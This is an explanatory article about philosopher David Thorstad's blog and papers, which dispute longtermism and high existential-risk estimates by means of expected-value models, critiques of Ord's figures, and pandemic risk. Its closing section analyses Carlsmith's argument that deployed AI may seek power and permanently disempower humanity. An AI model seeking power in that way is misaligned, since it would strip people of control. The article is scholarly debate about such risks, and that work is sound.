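# David Thorstad's Reflective Altruism blog: its critiques of longtermism and of existential-risk estimates

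## The author, the blog and the claims it disputes

Reflective Altruism is a blog about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good. The philosopher David Thorstad started it in December 2022 and was still posting in 2026. In most posts he argues against two views common in the movement: that the far future should largely determine what we do now, and that humanity runs a high risk of destroying itself this century. In others he criticises conduct in the movement's institutions and meeting places. He spent three years at an Oxford institute with close ties to effective altruism, and he accepts much of the moral theory his opponents start from.

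### Thorstad and his blog

Thorstad studied philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College, taught high-school mathematics for a year in Massachusetts, and finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020. According to his CV, he joined the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for academic research on how to do good most effectively, that July. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he had taken the position mostly as a job, at the height of the pandemic, and that work on the long-term future came with it. He kept working on the subject because he thought the ideas were influential enough that it was important to get them right. Since August 2023 he has been an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, where he also works on bounded rationality, which concerns what is rational for agents with limited time, memory and information.

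Thorstad announced the blog on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the name Ineffective Altruism. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) admitted that the name was harsher than he intended and had misled readers about how serious the posts were. It also overlapped with an older online discussion that he wanted nothing to do with. By May 2023 he had renamed the blog Reflective Altruism, and in 2024 he finished moving the site to a matching domain. He had planned two or three short posts a week, but found that readers preferred long ones and settled on a weekly post, often of three to five thousand words. After starting at Vanderbilt, he cut this to one every two weeks.

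Most of his readers are effective altruists. When one of them suggested that he copy every post to the EA Forum, he declined, saying that he is not an effective altruist and needs to keep some distance. Someone else now copies posts there through an account named Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster. On 26 December 2025 that account posted the tenth part of his series on the movement's habits of reasoning (EA Forum, 2025). *Getting it right (Part 4)* followed in March 2026. It belongs to a series on what Thorstad admires in effective altruists, and this part discusses their willingness to engage with critics.

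In *Reflective Altruism*, his application to the funding platform Manifund, Thorstad put the cost of running the blog at about $550 a year for web hosting, Twitter and text-to-speech audio. He asked for $1,000, and warned that anyone who thinks near-term existential risk is very high might count him "among the worst people ever born". Manifund gave him $2,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker from the same circles with a strong interest in existential risk, paid for Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a paper in which he rejects a family of formal arguments that AI agents will tend to seek power. He discloses these grants. If they influence him at all, it should be toward his funders' opinions, so they are a poor reason to discount his objections, though they might affect how gently he puts them.

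### Longtermism, existential risk and expected value

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many people ask governments to think decades or perhaps a century ahead, but longtermists think that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that long-term effects usually determine which act is best. Thorstad mostly criticizes this strong form, and he told Into AI Safety that his disagreements shrink as the claim gets weaker. He agrees that the future matters but doubts that work on the distant future should come before work on poverty, global health or the treatment of animals.

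Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. Longtermists consider an existential catastrophe far worse than such a war because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived afterwards.

To compare a small chance of preventing such a loss with a sure benefit today, longtermists usually use expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A donor with $1 million could save 200 people at $5,000 per life, the figure Thorstad uses for effective charity now. Suppose the donor could instead lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. This second gift saves ten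 trillion divided by a billion, or 10,000, lives in expectation. That is fifty times as many as the first, even though the gift will almost certainly make no difference. If only ten billion people are still to come, the second gift saves only ten lives in expectation, and the donor should save the 200 people instead.

Thorstad accepts the multiplication but disputes the numbers used in it: how many people will live in the future, how likely they are to exist, and how much anyone can change that likelihood.

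Expected-value calculations can give strange results when the numbers are large enough. On the podcast, Thorstad gave the example of an action with a 10⁻²⁰ probability of bringing about a future of 10⁴⁰ people. Its expected value is 10²⁰ lives, which far exceeds anything a charity could achieve this year. Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. It holds that for any sure outcome, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble the better choice. In 2023 Thorstad listed fanaticism among the views he accepts or finds sympathetic, but by October 2025 he was no longer sure where he stood.

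Thorstad does think it is hard to escape. One way out is to cap how much value any outcome can have. But if a world of ten billion people is already half as good as a world could be, then adding another 10²⁹⁷ people could never be worth more than the first ten billion were, which looks arbitrary. Another way out is to ignore very small probabilities. He suspects there is something right in this, but finds it difficult to state without raising new problems.

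### The estimates in *The Precipice*

The best-known estimates of existential risk, and the blog's main target, come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each source of risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
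| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord offered these as orders of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In his estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and engineered pandemics are over three hundred times as dangerous as natural ones. Nearly all the risk comes from the threats in the top four rows, which, unlike asteroids, have no long record of past events from which to estimate a frequency. Disagreements about the total are therefore mostly about how far to trust informed judgement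 on unprecedented threats.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it. People still quote his 2020 figures. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report that Thorstad reviews on the blog, also takes its definition of an existential catastrophe from Ord's book.

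Thorstad calls this outlook existential risk pessimism, the claim that existential risk this century is very high (about 20%, for concreteness). He thinks the true level is much lower, and told Into AI Safety that longtermists exaggerate the risk from AI most, followed by the risk from pandemics. The dispute is friendly, and Thorstad credits Ord with a substantial share of the mathematical models he uses to argue against the value of reducing existential risk.

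### Where Thorstad agrees with his opponents

In *Blog update*, Thorstad lists views he accepts or is sympathetic to. They include fanaticism, consequentialism (the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes), totalism (a world is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves it) and the maximisation of expected value. These premises lead many people to longtermism. Thorstad recalls that when he arrived in Oxford in 2020, people there widely thought the combination led almost inevitably to longtermism.

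In doing so, he gives up the easiest replies. Someone who rejects totalism can say that people who never come to exist have lost nothing, and that preventing extinction for their sake achieves little. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mentions this reply as one way to resist the argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but he doesn't pursue it. He instead disputes the premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

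Because Thorstad shares so much of the longtermists' moral framework, they cannot dismiss his objections for resting on different moral values, and any objection that succeeds does so by standards they accept. But sharing the framework also leaves him with few other arguments if the numbers turn out to favour their side. His case depends on claims about risk, population and what we can predict, which a critic can check one at a time.

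### The series and the papers behind them

Thorstad organises the blog into series, and four of the main ones each set out one of his journal papers for a wider audience.

| Series | Claim in dispute | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils | High risk makes it astronomically valuable to reduce risk | *High Risk, Low Reward*, *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023 |
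| Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk | Leading calculations of that value are sound | Same title, *Ethics*, 2024 |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | Self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human | Same title, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025 |
| The scope of longtermism | Long-term effects decide a large class of our choices | Same title, *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, forthcoming as of June 2026 |

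The "time of perils" is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

The paper on scope attacks longtermism most directly, since it asks how many decisions the theory governs. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Riley Harris identifies three features of ordinary decisions that limit that number. The effects of an act may fade quickly, which Thorstad calls rapid diminution. They may last but be so unpredictable that the possible benefits and harms cancel out. And we may be unaware of the options that would do the most for the far future. Thorstad says that most decisions have at least one of these features, but he allows that a few may have none, so he does not conclude that longtermism is false everywhere.

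The longest series, "Exaggerating the risks", had seventeen parts by the end of 2024 and covers climate change, AI and biological threats. "Epistemics", "Billionaire philanthropy", "Belonging" and "Human biodiversity" are about the movement's conduct. A shorter series, "Harms", covers the possible ill effects of efforts to reduce existential risk, including distraction, surveillance and delayed technology.

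Thorstad considers much of his academic work significantly better than his blogging, and in comments on the EA Forum he describes the blog as outreach. He prefers both sides of an argument to have been peer reviewed. He told Into AI Safety that he wrote about the singularity hypothesis around 2021 partly because good philosophers had defended it in print, whereas people kept asking him to answer forum posts and chat threads. By his own standard, the posts on climate and biological risk have weaker support than those on the value of reducing risk, because none of the five papers on longtermism that he listed at the end of 2024 is about either threat.

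When writing for effective altruists, who like to attach a personal probability to each claim, Thorstad tries to be precise about how plausible he finds things. He leaves such probabilities out of his papers because, he explains, the arguments in a paper on, say, the time of perils would not support any particular number, and referees would make him remove it. When he calls the case for a hypothesis inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly that case fails.

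Many of Thorstad's academic readers already doubt the claims he disputes. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the paper on power-seeking theorems partly because the editor saw the arguments it criticised as "computer scientists verging into bad philosophy of mind and futurism", and thought even rebutting them might make them seem respectable. In his draft of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad made the modest claim that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". Partly because a referee wanted a stronger claim, he says in the published introduction that under many assumptions short-term projects are more valuable, even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed.

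Thorstad is now drawing the papers together in a book, *Beyond longtermism*. In October 2025 he described it to Into AI Safety as his next project but named no publisher. PhilPeople's *Vanderbilt University Department of Philosophy* page did not list it among his forthcoming works in June 2026. With Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett, he also edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), a free 608-page collection by both supporters and critics.

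Thorstad dislikes what he calls one-shot objections, which claim to find a single fatal flaw. He thinks longtermism initially looks rather good, so any objection that could defeat it alone must rest on a very strong premise, and he is usually sceptical of such premises. In the new book he plans instead to combine a number of moderate challenges, each of which most people could accept, and which together favour more traditional priorities. He plans to end with a positive case for working on the short and medium term.

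## Does high risk make reducing risk more valuable?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high estimates of existential risk count against the astronomical value thesis, the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomically high expected value. Many longtermists cite high estimates, such as Ord's one in six, to support the thesis, because preventing a disaster is usually more valuable the likelier the disaster is. Thorstad replies that if humanity faces a large risk every century, saving it from this century's dangers probably only leaves it exposed to the next century's.

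### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

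At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or as much as four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

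fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth removes 2 percentage points, and the future at stake is worth 5v. When risk is 2%, cutting it by a tenth removes 0.2 percentage points, and the future at stake is worth 50v. The gain is 0.1v in both cases, because higher risk leaves more danger to remove but shortens the future by the same factor.

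If we measure reductions in percentage points instead, higher risk makes them less valuable. Taking one point off the risk gains 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. The reduction from 20% may well be easier, but the model leaves out costs. Even an action that cut risk by a tenth in every century for ever would gain only about 0.56v at 20% risk. Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow over time. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at 20% risk and 49,950v at 0.2%, so faster growth widens the gap in favour of low risk.

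Still, 0.1v is a lot. If ten billion people live in each century, it amounts to a billion lives, and saving that many with bed nets at $5,000 a life would cost $5 trillion. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that for some of the work, the benefits to people now alive may justify its cost. He disputes the further claim that its value far exceeds that of every other cause. On the simple model, an action that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth saves a hundredth of a life.

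### A short time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best way out is the time of perils hypothesis, because it makes the danger temporary. Let the perils last N centuries, counting this one, and let the later risk be s per century. A safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. If r is 20%, f is 10%, the later risk is 1 in 10,000 and the perils last two centuries, the first term is 0.1 × 0.36v = 0.036v. The chance of reaching safety rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, and a safe future is worth 9,999v, so the two terms add up to almost exactly 160v. Other assumptions give very different gains.

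| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The formula reproduces every entry in the table. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.) The numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured these risks, but they show how quickly the value falls. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for this weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time.

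High risk does make reducing risk more valuable if the danger will soon pass, as intuition suggests. With two perilous centuries, the gain from reducing risk is 160v if the present risk is 20%, but about 20v if it is 2%.

### Reasons to expect safety

Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will presumably be even more powerful. They therefore need to give a reason to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad examines three.

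Some hope that settling space will protect us, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. Thorstad agrees that it would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risk this century at about 1 in 10,000, so removing it would barely change the total. Pessimists attribute most of the risk to engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. The distance between stars might give more protection, but he expects interstellar settlement to take many millennia, which is too long if the time of perils is to be short.

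A second argument comes from an economic growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk climbs for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that pessimists blame most of the risk on technology and little on consumption. Technology contributes to both sectors of the model, so Aschenbrenner's results may not hold if technology is the main source of risk. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids because people could also use them to steer asteroids towards the Earth. Finally, the result depends on societies dividing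 their resources optimally, but pessimists complain that governments badly neglect existential risk.

The third hope is that humanity will grow wiser. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who named the time of perils, thought our power had outgrown our wisdom, and Ord hopes humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He estimates that a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as the largest countries do now, and so at most twenty times the reason to act, while the pessimist needs risk to fall by a factor of thousands. The comparison is loose, because a twentyfold stronger motive might reduce risk by much more or much less than twentyfold, but he is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how virtue would reduce risk so much.

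In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility his opponents rely on most, that advanced AI could end the time of perils, as too large a question for the paper. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI and the long-term future, argued for this possibility in reply to an early version of the argument. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat biological threats, well-behaved AI to block dangerous AI, and stable AI policing to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%, and says Thorstad needs to be more than 99% sure it will never come. Shulman lists these mechanisms without modelling any of them, but Thorstad's three rebuttals don't address most of them.

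Matthew Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, disputes the assumption that the rate of risk is constant. A risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he finds far too low. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may go through the transition to superintelligent AI only once. Superintelligent AI may also be impossible, in which case it never posed any risk. Rendall thinks it is reasonable to assign a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that it was just his subjective judgement.

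Uncertainty about the rate supports his case less than the point about transitions does. If constant risks of 20% and 0.01% per century are equally likely, humanity has about a 50% chance of lasting another fifty centuries, compared with about one in 200 at a constant 10%. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth still gains exactly 0.1v in either case, because at 20% humanity is unlikely to last long even if it survives this century, and at 0.01% the cut removes very little risk. The gain is large only if risk is high now and low later in the same world, as with a transition. If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterward, the same cut is worth 200v.

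### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad's next paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), finds three problems with published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. In one such estimate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

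First, Bostrom's calculation uses cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity must bring the risk in each century down to about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in risk per century, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive can control.

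A reader of the blog version, Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replied with a "time of perils" scenario, in which humanity faces a 10% risk per century for ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk per century after that. Reducing this century's risk by a hundred-millionth of its level would then save, in expectation, about 390,000 of the future lives Bostrom counts. The reader's own figure of 1.4 million is too high. Giving the scenario only 5% credence lowers the 390,000 to about 19,000. Thorstad is right about what Bostrom's figure requires if risk is constant, but his correction is much weaker if the danger is concentrated in a few centuries.

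The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk that remains from other sources and in later periods. If background risk is 20% per century, the expected number of future lives falls from Bostrom's 10¹⁶ to four billion. If it is 0.1%, the number falls to about 10¹². Thorstad applies this to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%. In their most favourable model, this would cost between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20%, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending also reduces risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two models give costs in the tens of thousands of dollars or more.

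Third, Bostrom and others assume that the population will stay near the maximum that available resources can support. Demographers instead base their projections on how many children people are likely to have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing wipes us out. That is hundreds of thousands of times fewer than 10¹⁶.

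Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) work out the consequences in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective? Not in standard population models*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad reports their finding that a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. Preventing such disasters, or raising the birth rate, might then compete with preventing extinction on cost-effectiveness. This is more awkward for longtermists than a smaller total number of future lives, because it removes the supposed reason for treating extinction as a special case.

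A projection of this kind depends on the assumption that people will go on reproducing as they do now. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, doubts that anyone can extrapolate standard population models past the invention of artificial wombs. Thorstad answers that decades of fertility treatment and household machines have not stopped the decline, and he leaves digital minds out of the projections. He also tests a very optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending to prevent extinction is more valuable than spending on global health as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead pause for a thousand years on each planet, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

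### Small chances of enormous stakes

Critics can accept all three of Thorstad's corrections and still argue that the expected value of preventing extinction is huge. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that a 10% chance that near-zero risk is attainable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first would together lower that value by a factor of only 100. A 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe lowers it by another factor of 100. He argues that these reductions hardly matter when the future could hold 10⁵² happy lives. The probability of a future would have to shrink as fast as its size grows to offset such numbers, and he thinks any doubt that it does is enough to restore the huge expected value.

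Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that an expected value averages over every model we take seriously, so a 1% chance of extremely high stakes can outweigh a 99% chance of low ones. On this view, Thorstad has to show that the time of perils hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just that the case for it is weak.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, posted in December 2025, Thorstad says his opponents use a nontrivial probability gambit, in which they assign a convenient probability to a claim without offering new evidence for it. To show that anyone can name more high-stakes possibilities, he invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The strong form of the time of perils combines several claims: risk is now 10–20% per century, it will fall within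 a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay down without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to start from a 1% probability that all of these claims are true.

He also thinks the gambit gets weaker with repeated use. His strategy of "shedding zeroes" combines separate doubts about risk, population, moral theory and decision theory, each of which lowers the value of longtermist projects by some orders of magnitude. Longtermists who answer every doubt by conceding that they are probably wrong, but might be right, must accept a lower value each time. The accumulated uncertainty may even push the chance of success below the level at which some philosophers would ignore it. Bradley Monton sets that level at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

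Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the true probability is negligible. He added that Thorstad's paper had argued only that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive, not that its probability is negligible. The wording of the earlier draft supports Chappell. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) wrote that the hypothesis is "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. That conclusion doesn't follow from that premise for someone who maximises expected value. In discussion of the draft, Thorstad granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically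 valuable again. The published argument would have been clearer if he had said so there.

In the worked example, if we put 1% credence in the two-century time of perils with a later risk of 1 in 10,000, and 99% in a constant risk of 20%, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. That is seventeen times the simple model's answer, and 94% of it comes from the hypothesis with 1% credence. Chappell is right about the logic. The time of perils contributes most of the value unless its probability is below about 1 in 1,600, and Thorstad's objections to space settlement, growth and wisdom can't lower it that far on their own, because he has not dealt with AI.

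But 1.7v need not be astronomical. Suppose $1 million could cut this century's risk by a billionth of its level. With ten billion people per century, the donor would save about 170 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the 200 the same money would save through bed nets. If there were also only a one in ten chance that the future is worth having, and a one in ten chance that the population stays large, the contribution from the time of perils would fall to 0.016v, less than the simple model gives without a time of perils.

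It works less well as the imagined future gets safer. If the later risk is one in a million per century, the same one-tenth cut with two-century perils is worth 16,000v, or 160v at 1% credence. To keep the contribution at 1.6v, we would have to consider this outcome a hundred times less likely than the milder one. That discount seems too steep if safety comes from the permanent AI enforcement Shulman describes, which would probably either remove nearly all the risk or fail. It is more reasonable if safety depends on each generation behaving well. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to futures with infinitely many happy minds, but the method breaks down there. As one of his readers pointed out, if any chance of infinite value counts, every action has infinite expected value, so we can no longer use expected value to choose between them.

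Costs matter as much as credences here. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If smaller sums do proportionately as much, $1 million has a 1 in 100 million chance of averting one. At 20% risk per century, that chance is worth 500 lives even on the simple model, which is more than the bed nets would save. A longtermist who trusts this estimate could therefore accept Thorstad's mathematics and still fund AI safety, but could no longer justify it by claiming that its value is astronomical.

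### How many decisions longtermism governs

Thorstad (2021) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that even if some acts have enormous long-term value, we may face choices that include one less often than longtermists suppose, because long-term effects tend to fade, cancel out or depend on options we haven't thought of. He accepts one exception, the American government's programme to find dangerous asteroids. The economist Philip Trammell objects that anyone with a dollar to give can give it to a group that supports asteroid monitoring, which Greaves and MacAskill had already argued does more than twice as much long-term good as the best global health charity does in the short term. If so, every decision about where to donate falls within longtermism's scope, however unpredictable other projects are. Thorstad could reply that governments may already have paid for the most useful monitoring,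 or that high risk from AI leaves little future for asteroid detection to protect, but Trammell is right that neither argument appears in the paper. His objection doesn't apply to choices that don't involve donating, such as which career to pursue or how to vote, so longtermists still need to answer Thorstad's three arguments in those cases.

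## Are the risk estimates exaggerated?

In "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad argues that leading effective altruists have greatly overestimated the chance of several existential catastrophes. He mostly examines the reasons they give for their estimates and only occasionally offers an estimate of his own.

Lower risk estimates reduce the value of risk reduction for future generations less than one might expect. In the simple model, cutting the risk from one threat by a tenth gains a tenth of that threat's share of all existential risk, multiplied by v, the value of a century. Dividing every estimate by a hundred leaves the shares unchanged, so the gain stays the same. The case for prioritizing AI or pandemics therefore weakens most if people have exaggerated those risks more than the others.

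### Climate change

John Halstead, a member of the movement who researched climate change for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, put the risk much lower than Ord's one in 1,000. He built several models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000 over all time. He expected current policies to lead to about 2.7°C of warming, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. Burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would most likely cause 7°C of warming but would not release enough carbon to start runaway heating.

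Warming might also do its worst damage indirectly, by provoking a war between great powers. Halstead's best guess for such indirect risks was again about one in 100,000, and he struggled to get an estimate above one in 1,000. This guess has much less support than his work on direct effects, because he found almost no research and had to build his own rough model. Even so, Ord's figure is at the top of the range Halstead thought he could defend.

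Thorstad agrees that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone. He told Into AI Safety that it is wrong to call it an existential risk, and also wrong to conclude that we needn't work on it. Ord's total risk estimate of one in six would fall by less than 1% of its value if climate change posed no risk at all.

### Engineered pandemics

Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics contributes far more to the total. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, looks for the argument behind this number in Ord's discussion, which describes rapid progress in biotechnology, escapes from laboratories, past weapons programmes and the spread of powerful techniques to more people. Thorstad accepts most of these facts, but objects that they don't show how a pandemic could end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. Ord concludes, for example, that even the most secure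 laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens as dangerous as the 1918 flu "or worse". Nobody thinks a repeat of 1918 would have a one in 30 chance of ending humanity, so the argument depends entirely on the pathogens that are worse.

Thorstad gave a dozen reasons for doubt in earlier posts in the series. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Public health measures may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, yet an expert he quotes judged that in 20 years they produced nothing that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page report for the American government on dangerous virus research modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk.

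Thorstad also corrects a factual error in Ord's best example of people who want to destroy humanity, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents. The cult expected its own members to survive the apocalypse and rebuild first Japan and then the world. Effective altruists use this example often, which suggests that they would have trouble finding another. Such groups are still dangerous, because people who mean to spare themselves could release something they cannot control. But the correction removes the main evidence that organised groups have wanted to kill everyone.

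A reader of Part 13 replied that a programme using the science of 1985 is a poor guide to one in 2024, let alone 2085. He added that nobody could yet have data on what amateurs will be able to do in 2085, however dangerous that turns out to be. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the comparison with the Soviet programme. But it doesn't justify an estimate of one in 30, and another reader noted that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

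Thorstad overreaches when he says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim. One critic, otherwise an admirer of the blog, pointed out that in Part 10 he supports this with a group of researchers at King's College London, a panel convened by one of them, and one further paper. Part 11 adds the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated risks and then tried to change one another's minds. Thorstad reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, lowered their median estimate of existential risk from biology from 0.1% to 0.01%. According to the same critic, he leaves out the domain experts, who raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. That is about a third of Ord's estimate of one in 30, and Ord had said that his figures could easily be three times too high. Thorstad therefore gets strong support from the tournament's superforecasters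 but little from its experts.

Thorstad favours preparing for pandemics. Interviewed by Pierson and Gibert for *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast Bio(un)ethical, he praised effective altruists as one of the few groups to sound the alarm before COVID-19. But he questions whether this work is worth more than preventing malaria if we don't count the whole future of humanity among its benefits.

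In Parts 15 and 16, from 2024, Thorstad responds to claims that language models add to the biological risk. Developers have since become more worried. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards for this reason. These assessments make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI could give more people access to dangerous techniques. But failing to rule out such help does not show that a model would provide it. The assessments also concern weapons that might kill many people, and do not estimate the chance of extinction.

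### Carlsmith's argument about AI

Ord estimates that AI is the largest existential risk. Thorstad's posts on AI discuss Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the argument for this risk into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six probabilities together. Thorstad did the same when he reviewed the report.

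| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 30% |
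| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.00002% |

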